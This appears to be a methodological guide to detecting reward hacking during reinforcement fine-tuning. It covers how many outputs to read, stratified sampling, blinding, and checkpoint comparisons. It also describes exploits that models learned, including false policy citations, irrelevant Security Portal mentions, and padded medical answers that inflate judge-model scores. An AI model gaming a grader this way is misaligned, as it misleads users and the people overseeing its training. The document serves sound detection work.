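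With a new grader and a cheap model, it makes sense to start with short runs, then read outputs from widely spaced checkpoints during the long run. With a well-tested grader and an expensive model, the customer can skip most of the short runs and concentrate on reading outputs during the long run, pausing the job if the service allows it. The long-run readings are needed in either case to catch exploits that develop slowly.

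Any sudden jump in reward justifies reading an extra checkpoint on each side of it. When Corbitt's model found its false headline, the average predicted score rose from about 3 to about 180. An exploit that spreads as slowly as the planted layout may produce no visible jump, so the customer still needs the evenly spaced readings.

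## How many outputs to read, and which ones

The Copernicus reader took 20 outputs from each validation run. A sample of that size will almost certainly include an exploit that appears in half of the outputs, but it will probably miss one that appears in one output out of a hundred. Once a reader has decided how rare an exploit is worth catching, they can calculate how many outputs to read.

### The chance of seeing an exploit

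Suppose an exploit has prevalence p and the reader draws n outputs at random. Each output has a chance of 1 − p of being free of the exploit. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all n are free of it is (1 − p)^n, so

chance of seeing the exploit at least once = 1 − (1 − p)^n

For a 95% chance, the reader needs n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| Prevalence | Chance of a sighting in 20 outputs | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
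|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 98.8% | 14 |
| 10% | 87.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 64.2% | 59 |
| 1% | 18.2% | 299 |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure of 299 for safety tests that look for a harmful response occurring 1% of the time. For rare exploits the number is close to 3/p, where p is the exploit's prevalence, so halving the prevalence doubles the reading. Accepting an 80% chance of seeing the exploit, rather than 95%, cuts the number to a little over half. A single sighting can look like a one-off slip, so a reader may want to see the exploit at least twice. For an exploit with 10% prevalence, a 95% chance of that requires 46 outputs, compared with 29 for seeing it at least once.

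The formula slightly underestimates the chance of finding an exploit when the reader reads a large share of one validation run. If five of 100 saved outputs contain the exploit, reading 30 of the 100 finds at least one case 84% of the time, compared with 79% under the formula. Reading all 100 shows every case in the run. But the run is itself a sample of what the model would write, so the formula still applies to conclusions about the model, with n = 100.

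This assumes that the reader recognises the exploit on sight. If the reader recognises it only half the time, the p in the formula becomes p/2, and catching an exploit that appears in 10% of outputs takes 59 outputs instead of 29. Even that is optimistic, because readers tend to miss the same thing repeatedly. Someone who regards "as the policy explicitly states" as good style will approve it every time, however many outputs they read.

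Wang and colleagues gave a language model three outputs from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps and asked it to flag reward hacking. This fixed monitor raised no alarm in three of the six runs, all on health questions. A sample of three outputs has only a 49% chance of including an exploit when 20% of outputs contain one, but a 94% chance when 60% do. In one of the missed runs, the exploit reached 60% of the high-scoring outputs soon after onset. The later samples very probably contained it, but the monitor did not flag it. A second version that also received the scores missed the same three runs.

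A customer can directly measure how often a reader recognizes an exploit. For safety tests, Kaur recommends using a positive control, a model known to have the harmful capability, to find out how often the test detects it. A customer can similarly rewrite ten good answers so that they contain an exploit, mix them in with the rest without telling the reader, and count how many the reader marks.

### What a clean sample shows

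Suppose the reader finds nothing in n outputs. A high prevalence would make such a clean sample unlikely, so the reader can ask which prevalence would leave only a 5% chance of it:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the prevalence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, for samples of more than 30.

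For 30 clean outputs the rule gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. The sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than about one output in ten contains the exploit, but it is weak evidence against a rarer one. An exploit in 5% of outputs would be absent from 21% of 30-output samples, and an exploit in 1% of outputs would be absent from 74% of them. If Copernicus answers 2,000 questions a month, a 5% exploit means 100 bad answers a month.

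The upper limit is a worst case, and Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object to treating it as the likely value. Zero is also a poor estimate, because a small sample can't establish that the risk is zero. They suggest 2/(5n) as the single best estimate, which is 1.3% for 30 clean outputs. This estimate is useful for comparing two graders after clean samples of different sizes, but the 10% upper limit matters more when deciding whether to put the model in front of clients.

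How far a clean sample should reassure the reader also depends on what the reader believed beforehand. Kaur expresses this with a likelihood ratio:

odds after = odds before × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Here p₁ is the exploit prevalence that worries the reader, and p₀ is the prevalence the reader would accept. If p₀ is zero and p₁ is 10%, the ratio after 30 clean outputs is 0.042, so a reader who started at even odds should put the chance of the exploit at about 4%. A reader who started at four to one in favour of an exploit, perhaps because the judge model was untested, should still put the chance at about 14%. If p₁ is 1%, the ratio is 0.74, and a reader who started at even odds should still put the chance at 43%.

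### Several outputs to one prompt

The detection formula assumes that outputs are independent, but outputs to the same prompt are usually correlated because an exploit often depends on the task. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports an extreme case. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs across one collection of tasks, HCAST, but on one task from another collection, RE-Bench, it eventually cheated in every run. Reading a hundred runs of that task would have revealed almost nothing about the other tasks.

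The usual measure of this likeness is the intraclass correlation, ρ, the share of total variance that lies between groups, where each group is the set of outputs to one prompt. At ρ = 0, two outputs to the same prompt are no more alike than outputs to different prompts, and at ρ = 1, the model either always uses the exploit on a given prompt or never does.

If the reader takes m outputs to each prompt and each output has variance σ², the total for one prompt has variance

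mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first term comes from the single outputs and the second from the pairs. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work on surveys in the 1960s. Dividing by it gives the effective number of outputs:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

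Suppose the reader takes eight outputs to each of eight prompts and ρ is 0.5. The 64 outputs carry about as much information as 64/4.5, or about 14, independent ones. With perfect correlation the effective number would be eight, because each prompt would count as one observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out. More outputs to the same prompts soon add little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to repeated ratings of one item and notes that the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which in this example is two per prompt.

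A correlation of 0.5 may be low. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each. The correlation between attempts at the same problem had a median of 0.744 and ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on 80% of the problems. At the median correlation, five outputs to one prompt give as much information as 1.26 independent outputs.

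On Azure, the older default of five outputs for each of 100 validation prompts gives 500 outputs per run. At a correlation of 0.744, these are equivalent to about 126 independent outputs. Reading one output per prompt already gives 100, so reading the other 400 adds the equivalent of about 26. Zhou and colleagues measured the correlation for correct solutions, not exploits, and at a low sampling temperature (0.3), which makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike. The correlation would probably be lower at the higher temperatures common in training. Zhou and colleagues advise running each problem two or three times to measure the correlation, then using the rest of the budget for more problems.

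The effective number describes how precisely a sample estimates prevalence. As Kaur warns, it is only a shortcut for calculating the chance of seeing an exploit at all. A beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own exploit rate, is sounder. For the 64 outputs above and an exploit at 10% prevalence, it gives an 89% chance of at least one sighting. In this example, putting the effective number, 14.2, into the detection formula understates the chance at 78%, while treating all 64 outputs as independent overstates it at 99.9%.

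Repeated outputs are still useful for checking whether one suspicious answer is typical of the model's replies to that prompt.

### Choosing outputs by purpose

A random sample represents everything the model writes, which makes it the right sample for estimating prevalence. It is an inefficient way of finding an exploit, because an exploit raises the score and so tends to collect among the high scorers. Suppose that at one checkpoint an exploit appears in 5% of outputs, spread like this:

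| Outputs, by score | Share of all outputs | Prevalence of the exploit | Outputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 10% | 25% | 11 |
| Middle | 80% | 3% | 99 |
| Bottom tenth | 10% | 1% | 299 |
| All | 100% | 5% | 59 |

Eleven outputs from the top tenth do the work of 59 random ones, and the same work among the lowest scorers takes 299.

Many people look for mistakes by reading the lowest-scoring outputs first, which can miss answers with inflated scores. OpenAI's medical example includes code that lists every answer scoring below 1.0 as a mistake. This was sensible before training, when it flagged 84 of the base model's 100 answers and revealed near-misses such as "gallstone ileus" for "gall stone ileus". During a later training run, the model began padding its answers, and scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points. Any padded answer that reached full marks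 would have dropped off such a list, and the others would have moved away from the bottom of it.

Corbitt told The Cognitive Revolution that after each short training run, his team shows the customer some low-scoring outputs. These show where the judge is too harsh. To find where it is too generous, the customer has to read high-scoring outputs, as Corbitt's team does before training, or a random sample, which he also recommends after 50 or 100 steps. Low-scoring outputs are still worth reading for a few minutes near the start of a job, because failed attempts at an exploit score low. In Wu and Tang's runs, such attempts came well before the successful ones.

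Reading only the highest-scoring outputs can also miss problems. In the example of two runs with the same mean, Run B's false citations of the policy scored 0.7, while its answers to questions the policy does cover scored 0.9. A reader who took only the highest scores would have seen the citations that happened to be true. Sorting by the change in score puts the false ones first, since they gained 0.3 and the others gained 0.1. With one output per prompt, though, some of the largest gains come from an unlucky low score at the earlier checkpoint, so it is better to rank prompts by the change in average score over two or more outputs per checkpoint.

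| Outputs to read | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from different prompts | Estimating prevalence; finding exploits nobody expected | Few sightings of anything rare |
| Top tenth by score | Finding exploits that earn very high scores | Misses exploits that lift bad answers to middling scores |
| Largest gains since the last checkpoint | Finding habits that training has just strengthened | Real improvement produces gains too |
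| Outputs on which two graders disagree | Finding answers that only one grader overrates | Blind to a bias that both graders share |
| Unusual lengths or formats | Finding padding and templates cheaply | Many odd-looking outputs are harmless |
| Some from every kind of prompt | Finding exploits confined to one topic | Small topics need weighting in any overall figure |

Finding disagreements requires no extra grading when the grader already has two parts and the service reports both scores. Copernicus could look at answers with the wrong label whose explanation the judge model scored highly. A customer with a single grader can run a second judge over the saved outputs. Checking lengths and formats takes only a few lines of code.

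In *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?* (2025), Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on testing AI products, compare similar methods for choosing records of a product in use. They note that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality, and warn that a model trained to flag likely failures is biased towards the kinds it already detects. They advise exploring widely at first, relying more on targeted signals as the reader learns which ones work, and keeping some random records in every batch. For reward hacking, the random records matter most, because each targeted method relies on a guess about what an exploit will look like.

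### Correcting for a lopsided sample

A reader who takes extra outputs from the top tenth will see the exploit more often than a client would. To recover the overall prevalence, the reader has to keep the groups separate and weight each one by its true size. Statisticians call such a group a stratum. The estimate is

prevalence = sum over strata of (stratum's share of all outputs × share of the outputs read there that contain the exploit)

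Suppose the reader takes 30 outputs from the top tenth and 30 from the rest, and finds the exploit in nine of the first group and one of the second.

| Stratum | Share of all outputs | Read | With the exploit | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 0.1 | 30 | 9 (30%) | 3.0% |
| The rest | 0.9 | 30 | 1 (3.3%) | 3.0% |
| Total | 1.0 | 60 | 10 | 6.0% |

Dividing ten by 60 would have given 16.7%, nearly three times too high. The standard error of the weighted estimate is about 3.1 percentage points, the same as for 60 random outputs at 6% prevalence. But 60 random outputs would contain only three or four examples of the exploit on average, and the reader here has ten, which helps with describing the exploit and correcting the grader.

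Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the larger stratum. If the reader had found no exploits in the 30 outputs from that stratum, the estimate would have been 3%. By the rule of three, however, the exploit could still be present in nearly 10% of the stratum, which would bring the total to almost 12%. A reader who mainly wants to estimate prevalence should therefore read mostly from the larger stratum.

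The weights work only if every output belongs to exactly one stratum. The same output can have a high score, a large gain and an odd length, so a reader who combines these methods will find it simpler to estimate prevalence from the random outputs and use the others only for discovery.

### Rules of thumb and when to stop

The most specific published advice comes from product testing, where reviewers read traces, each the complete record of one user's session. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, recommend starting with 100 diverse traces and annotating at least the first 30 by hand, with free-text notes on anything that seems wrong. They suggest reviewing at least 100 traces in total and continuing until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure or changing the existing kinds, which qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation.

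Their longer guide, *AI Evals*, suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. A companion page, *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?* (2025), sets a goal of at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks, with 10 to 20 a week in between. If the outputs are random and independent, the detection formula can be used to calculate how rare a fault can be detected with each of these sample sizes.

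| Outputs read | Where the number comes from | Prevalence caught with 95% chance | Chance of catching 5% | Chance of catching 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Weekly check, low end | 26% | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | Weekly check, high end | 14% | 64% | 18% |
| 30 | First traces annotated by hand | 10% | 79% | 26% |
| 50 | Review after a change, high end | 6% | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | Full review | 3% | 99% | 63% |

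The advice works well for finding the faults that users encounter most often. If Corbitt is right that exploits soon become common, reading 30 to 50 outputs per checkpoint will also catch most reward hacking. None of these sample sizes is large enough to reliably catch an exploit that appears in 1% of outputs.

The count of 100 can overstate the chance of finding a new exploit. After the first 30 traces, Husain and Shankar let a coding agent search the remaining pool for examples of failures the reader has described, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. This saves a lot of time, but searching for known failures doesn't replace random sampling for finding unknown ones. If the agent picks every trace after the first 30, the figures for 30 apply to any exploit the reader hasn't yet noticed. *AI Evals* also suggests that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, since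 early errors cause later ones. Someone looking for exploits should note every failure, because otherwise a false citation could go uncounted when a wrong label appears above it in the same answer.

The rule "stop when nothing new turns up" doesn't specify how many outputs in a row must show no new kind of failure, but the reader can calculate a number with the detection formula. If the reader stops after 29 such outputs, an exploit at 10% prevalence has at most a 0.9^29, or 4.7%, chance of remaining undiscovered, because it must have been absent from those 29 and from everything before them. Keeping that chance below 5% for an exploit at 5% prevalence takes 59 outputs. These limits apply to each exploit separately. If the model has learned five unrelated exploits, each at 10% prevalence, the chance of missing at least one could be as high as 21%.

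*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the same kind of rule for any tolerance ε: stop after ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε) clean trials in a row. It also shows that the rule is hard to meet when the true rate is close to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1%, the rule needs 299 clean trials. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the tolerance, the first 299 trials are all clean only 22% of the time. A reader with a strict tolerance should therefore expect an occasional exploit even from an acceptable model, and should decide in advance how many to accept.

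Failures that appear only once also help show whether to read more outputs. If the reader gives each output a single label, the chance that the next output will need a new label is roughly the number of labels used exactly once divided by the number of outputs read. If four labels were each used once in 100 outputs, that chance is about 4%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

Whichever rule the reader adopts, the count of outputs read has to start again at each checkpoint. An exploit that the model learned at step 300 cannot appear in outputs from step 140, so finding no exploits in many outputs from step 140 is not evidence that the step 300 checkpoint is free of them.

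### A reading budget for 100 validation prompts

Suppose Copernicus has 100 validation prompts: 50 on data protection, 30 on staff and access, 15 on subcontractors and five on past incidents. As before, the 500-step job has a validation run every ten steps, but the customer now asks for two outputs per prompt. The second output makes the scores less noisy when ranking gains and gives the reader another output to check when the first looks odd. Each validation run produces 200 outputs, and the job produces 10,000 in total.

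The reader opens the same five validation runs as in the earlier sweep and plans to read 300 outputs, or 3% of the total.

| Step | Random, one per prompt | Top scorers | Largest gains | Odd or disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 140 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 260 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 380 | 30 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 40 |
| 500 | 60 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Reserve | | | | | 40 |
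| Total | 180 | 45 | 25 | 10 | 300 |

The last checkpoint gets the most attention because the customer is most likely to deploy it. Reading 60 random outputs from it gives a 95% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 5% of outputs, and the 20 top-scoring outputs are the entire top tenth of that run. At the earlier checkpoints, 30 random outputs are enough to give the same chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 10% of outputs.

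The reader spreads the random outputs across the four kinds of prompt. At step 500, 30 are on data protection, 18 on staff and access, nine on subcontractors and three on past incidents. In the smaller readings, the reader takes at least two outputs about past incidents. Otherwise, a random draw of 30 prompts would miss all five incident prompts 16% of the time, and the reader would not see an exploit confined to them.

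Suppose that at step 500 the reader finds false citations in nine of the 20 top scorers. Of the 60 random outputs, six happen to fall in the top tenth and the reader has already counted them. Among the other 54, one contains a false citation. The weighted estimate is

0.1 × 9/20 + 0.9 × 1/54 = 0.045 + 0.017 = 6.2%

The reader can now use the reserve to read a second output for each suspicious prompt. A binary search for the checkpoint where the problem began would add another 80 outputs, but checking for one known habit can be much faster than looking for anything wrong.

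*AI Evals* suggests a pace of 36 to 90 seconds per output, so reading 300 outputs takes between three and seven and a half hours. Copernicus should expect the slower end of that range, because the reader has to check each claim against the policy. Outputs from a model that uses tools can take far longer. At ten minutes for each recorded sequence of actions, reading 300 would take 50 hours.

A customer who doesn't have time for that should first cut the random outputs at the middle checkpoints, since an exploit that has spread by then will usually still be there at the end. In one hour, at 90 seconds per output, a reader could get through 40 outputs from the last validation run: 20 random ones from different prompts, the ten with the highest scores and the ten with the largest score gains since the first run. The 20 random outputs would probably reveal an exploit that appears in at least 14%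 of outputs. They would miss one that appears in 5% about a third of the time, and the reader would then find it only if it showed up among the high scores or large gains.

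## How to compare checkpoints side by side

The answers at steps 20 and 500 may seem different because training changed the model, but also because the customer sampled them with different settings, the model's answers vary from one try to the next, or the reader expected the later answers to be worse. A few simple precautions make the last three explanations much less likely.

### Giving every checkpoint the same test

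Each checkpoint should answer the same prompts, taken from outside the training set. Otherwise, an answer about encryption at step 20 and one about subcontractors at step 500 will differ mainly because the questions are different. Validation runs already reuse the same prompts. Training rollouts saved through a Bedrock grader cover only the prompts in each step's batch, so the customer can compare answers to the same prompt from different steps only if the job goes through the data more than once.

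The sampling settings should also match, including the temperature (which controls how random the word choice is), the output length limit and, for a reasoning model, the reasoning effort. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no clear standard for temperature or output length in published evaluations of reasoning models.

Mismatched sampling settings can especially distort comparisons with the starting model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the base model's performance dropped at temperatures above 1.0 as its text became less coherent, while the performance of the model trained by reinforcement learning stayed fairly stable. A customer who sampled the starting model at a high temperature and the trained one at a low temperature would attribute to training a gap partly caused by the settings. Even at the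 same temperature, the trained model's word choices were more predictable. On one set of maths problems, it needed a temperature of 0.9 to be as unpredictable as the base model was at 0.6. Some sameness in the outputs of later checkpoints may therefore be an ordinary effect of training, so the reader has to check whether the repeated words contribute to the answer.

The comparison should also include the starting model. The first validation run may come after some training, so the customer should query the starting model directly, changing only the model in the request. In OpenAI's example job, the request sets the reasoning effort to medium and requires every answer to follow a fixed JSON format. If the customer left out that format when querying the starting model, it might answer in loose paragraphs, and a reader could mistake the JSON layout of the later answers for a result of training.

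Comparing several outputs per prompt makes it less likely that a chance difference between checkpoints will be mistaken for an effect of training. Suppose the model cites the policy in half of its answers to a prompt, both before and after training. With one output from each checkpoint, there is a 25% chance that only the later one cites it. With two from each, the chance that both later outputs cite it and neither earlier one does is about 6%.

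### Hiding the score, the step and the order

The reader needs the prompt, the output and the policy, but should not see the score or the training step. Even someone working alone can hide these with a short script that gives each output a random code, shuffles the list and stores the key in a separate file.

People who see a machine's verdict tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 crowdworkers to label excerpts from community conversations, some with labels suggested by a language model and some without. A majority of the five people reading each excerpt chose 40% of GPT-4's proposed labels when they couldn't see them, and 81% to 87% when they could. The number of excerpts given one label, for people who based vaccine decisions on data, rose from four to 19 out of 200. A reader who counts occurrences of an exploit with the grader's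 verdict in view could get a similarly distorted count.

Visible scores can also make a bad grader look good. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to mark GPT-4's work, its average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was 0.79, compared with 0.47 against the unassisted labels. Expertise may not prevent this effect. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. Both experiments used suggested labels, not numerical scores, and some annotators may have changed their minds because the suggestion was right. But a customer who wants to check the grader independently needs judgements that the grader has not influenced.

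Hiding the grader's score achieves little if the reader applies the grader's marking scheme. In their study with planted exploits, Wang and colleagues report that two of them scored a sample of outputs using the ordinary judge's marking scheme, and their scores differed from the judge's by only 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement was reassuring in the study because the experiment depended on the ordinary judge being sound, but a customer is still trying to find out whether the grader is sound.

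Knowing the training step can sway a reader by setting expectations. Someone looking for reward hacking may read step 500 more harshly than step 20, while someone who paid for the run may read it more leniently. The closest evidence comes from studies of authorship. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of passages, one by a human author and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. Participants chose the AI passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels. However, *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable difference in ratings of short stories labelled as human, labelled as AI or left unlabelled.

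Medical research suggests when hiding this information matters. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* found that assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its benefit when the outcome was a matter of judgement. Odds ratios in those trials averaged 0.64 times those in trials with blinded assessors. A pooled analysis of subjective and objective outcomes found almost no difference. *The impact of blinding on trial results* reviews within-trial comparisons and concludes, with moderate certainty, that unblinded assessors probably overestimate benefits. By analogy, blinding should matter a great deal for a judgement such as "this answer evades the question" and hardly at all for counting a phrase with a text search.

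### Why shuffling helps

Reading checkpoints in order can also skew scores, because an exploit that is rare in the first batch may be common in the last, and the outputs a reader has already seen can affect how they score the next ones. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that a run of highly subjective texts led them to give lower subjectivity scores to the texts that followed.

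*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) measured a related effect in 803 people who sorted images of skin into melanomas and harmless moles. They worked in blocks of 80 images, of which either 20% or 50% were melanomas. Participants were less willing to call an image a melanoma after a block with few melanomas than after a block with many. The effect was just as strong in the second half of the next block, and medical expertise made no difference. However, it occurred only when the app had shown participants after each answer whether they were right. A visible score could act as the same kind of feedback if the reader treats it as the correct answer, so revealing the scores after the whole batch is safer than revealing them after each output.

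Without feedback, readers may drift the other way. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people widened a category to include borderline cases as clear ones became rarer, though several studies of visual search found no such shift. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* found a small widening when people judged what counts as mental illness. A reader working backwards from step 500 might also start to count doubtful cases by step 140.

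These studies don't show which way a reader's judgments of model outputs will drift. Shuffling the outputs helps either way because it spreads the drift evenly across checkpoints, so the drift isn't mistaken for a change in the model.

When outputs appear in pairs, the script should also randomise which one comes first. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, so the effect of position alone could be smaller than this five-point gap.

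Blinding often fails once an exploit becomes obvious. If most answers from late checkpoints open with "As the Copernicus Product Security Policy explicitly states", the reader soon learns to recognize them. When judging quality, the reader can partly fix this by deleting the phrase from every output first and then checking whether the rest answers the question.

### Open reading

The reader should first look for what has changed, without a list of expected changes. The script should group outputs by prompt, so that answers from, for example, the starting model, step 260 and step 500 appear together. It should label them A, B and C and reshuffle the letters for each prompt.

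The reader writes down every difference, including ones that look harmless or good. On the question about encryption in transit, the reader might write "A admits the policy doesn't cover this", "B is longer" and "C sends the client to the Security Portal, which has nothing to do with the question". After 20 or 30 prompts, the reader sorts the notes into candidate patterns and opens the key to see which patterns appear mainly in the later checkpoints. The reader checks the scores last, to see whether outputs with a candidate pattern tend to score higher than outputs to the same prompt without it.

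The Security Portal is a plausible candidate in this example. OpenAI's marking scheme for Copernicus includes two sample answers to a question about GDPR, the European data protection law. The one that mentions documents on the portal earns 1.0, and the one that says only that Copernicus follows GDPR earns 0.75. A judge model could learn from this to reward any mention of the portal, even in answers to unrelated questions.

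Open reading helps reviewers notice possible patterns, but it is a bad way to measure them. Reviewers' idea of a pattern changes as they take notes, so an output that seemed normal in the first ten minutes might count as an example of the pattern an hour later. They also pay most attention to whatever stood out first.

### Counting a named pattern

Counting begins with a written definition that stays fixed. For the portal, Copernicus might use three levels:

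| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| 0 | The answer doesn't mention the portal, or mentions it where the client needs it |
| 1 | The answer adds an irrelevant mention of the portal but still answers the question |
| 2 | The answer offers the portal in place of an answer |

The reader now judges outputs one at a time, with prompts and checkpoints shuffled together, and looks only for this pattern. The customer can then use the share of outputs that show the pattern at each checkpoint to look for when it began. Intermediate levels are useful because an exploit may appear in a weak form before it dominates the answers.

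Wang and colleagues tested whether people can apply such a scale consistently. They took 120 outputs from four of their runs, with ten from each run before the onset, ten around it and ten after it. After practising on separate examples, which the results exclude, five of the authors each labelled all 120 outputs. They gave a 0 if the exploit was absent, a 1 if it was weak or occasional, and a 2 if it was a stable or dominant part of the answer. They saw the prompt, the response, the type of task and a definition of the exploit, but not the training step, the reward, the period relative to the onset or one another's labels.

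All five readers gave the same label to 85 of the outputs, and at least four agreed on 101. They disagreed on the other 35, but for 34 of these they chose only between neighbouring levels, such as weak and dominant. Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the readers' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, was 0.897. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

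The audit shows that people can recognise an exploit when they know what to look for, but not that they would have discovered it. The readers had designed the experiment, and each had a definition of the planted exploit in front of them. The sample also left out the two health runs in which the model learned polite or friendly closings, which are probably among the easiest exploits to mistake for good manners.

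A customer's alpha may be lower even if the readers are equally careful, because the audit drew equally from before, around and after the onset. Suppose two readers each mark two outputs out of 100 and have only one of those in common. They gave the same label to 98 outputs, but alpha is about 0.49. If each had marked 50 and they had still disagreed on two, alpha would be about 0.96. For a rare pattern, the reader should look at the disputed outputs, since they often reveal a gap in the definition.

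High agreement doesn't make the labels correct, either. Readers can agree because they share a blind spot or have seen the same hint. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, all five annotators chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when working alone, but 38% when the software had already highlighted them.

### A paired comparison

Suppose Copernicus wants to know whether irrelevant mentions of the portal became more common between steps 260 and 500. The reader labels one output per checkpoint for each of 100 prompts, counting levels 1 and 2 as a mention.

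| | Mention at step 500 | No mention at step 500 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention at step 260 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| No mention at step 260 | 9 | 86 | 95 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

On 90 of the prompts the two checkpoints behave alike, so those prompts give no information about the direction of change. The other ten do. Nine have the mention only at step 500 and one has it only at step 260. If training had made no difference, each of the ten would be equally likely to fall either way, like a coin toss. The sign test calculates how often ten tosses would split at least as unevenly as nine to one, in either direction:

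p = 2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ = 22/1024 ≈ 0.02

Ten fair coin flips would split nine to one or more unevenly about 2% of the time. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, ten have nine heads and one has ten heads, and another eleven have nine or ten tails.

Pairing outputs by prompt makes the comparison more sensitive because it removes variation between prompts, some of which are likely to produce a mention of the portal at any checkpoint. Without pairing, a standard test for two separate samples (Fisher's exact test) would give p of about 0.08 for five mentions in 100 against 13 in 100.

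With so few differing prompts, one doubtful label could change the conclusion. If one of the nine had gone the other way, the split would have been eight to two and p would have been 0.11. With five or fewer differing prompts, p stays above 0.05 even if they all favour the same checkpoint. If the reader has several outputs per prompt, each prompt should still count once, for whichever checkpoint shows the pattern more often, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike.

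The calculation is valid only if the reader chose the pattern before seeing these outputs. Suppose the reader finds 20 unrelated habits through open reading, training affected none of them, and the checkpoints differ on ten prompts for each habit. The chance that at least one habit splits nine to one or more unevenly is about 35%. The reader will naturally pick that habit to test, and the test will give p of 0.02 or less even though training didn't change the habit. Correcting for the number of habits is difficult because nobody records all the ones they dismissed.

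*How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the same difficulty in social science. Researchers who fix their categories before reading may miss important concepts, but those who build categories from a set of texts and then measure them in the same texts can find effects that exist only in that sample. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because people easily find reasons for chance patterns. The paper recommends splitting the texts at random, exploring one part freely, and using the other only once, for the measurement.

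The fresh outputs should preferably answer different prompts, because a second answer to an old prompt may repeat a quirk of that prompt and so provides a weaker check. But splitting 100 validation prompts in half leaves too few for counting. If the checkpoints differ on a tenth of the prompts, 50 prompts will yield about five differences, which is not enough for the sign test. A better split is 30 prompts for open reading, which is enough to notice common habits, and 70 for counting. Even then, all seven expected differences would have to be in the same direction to bring p below 0.05, so a customer who cares about rare patterns should write more validation prompts before the job starts. The customer should also set the counting prompts aside before anyone reads the outputs, because the service may have deleted the checkpoint by the time a reader suspects a pattern.

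## Exploits that readers found

Developers who publish accounts of real exploits rarely describe a systematic search. They tend to mention an exploit briefly before explaining how they fixed it, and many write only that they "observed" it, so it is often unclear whether someone found the exploit while reading outputs or started reading because a curve looked odd. None of the exploits below was clearly discovered through routine reading alone.

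Only one of these exploits, OpenAI's medical example, comes from a hosted reinforcement fine-tuning job. In the other cases the developers seem to have run the training themselves, but a customer's grader could have the same weaknesses. The self-praise and friendly closings that Wang, Hao and colleagues studied do not count as discoveries, because the researchers had planted the preferences that produced them.

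### Padded answers to medical questions

OpenAI trained o4-mini on 100 questions about patients and tested it on another 100. The prompt told the model to answer with exactly one phrase and to leave out explanations. The first grader was a piece of code that compared the wording of each answer with a reference answer. The reward stayed flat, so OpenAI switched to a judge model, GPT-4.1, with this marking scheme:

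| What the judge finds | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match in wording | +0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| Same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some words in common | +0.15 |
| Completely unrelated answer | −0.10 |

The judge added up every line that applied and kept the total between 0 and 1. Scores then rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers did not become more accurate. The model had started to pad them with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. OpenAI gives two examples:

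| Required answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|
| continue unfractionated heparin | "begin warfarin therapy and continue unfractionated heparin for ≥5 days", then instructions to overlap the drugs until a clotting test reaches its target |
| aspirin | "chewable aspirin 325 mg stat plus nitroglycerin…" |

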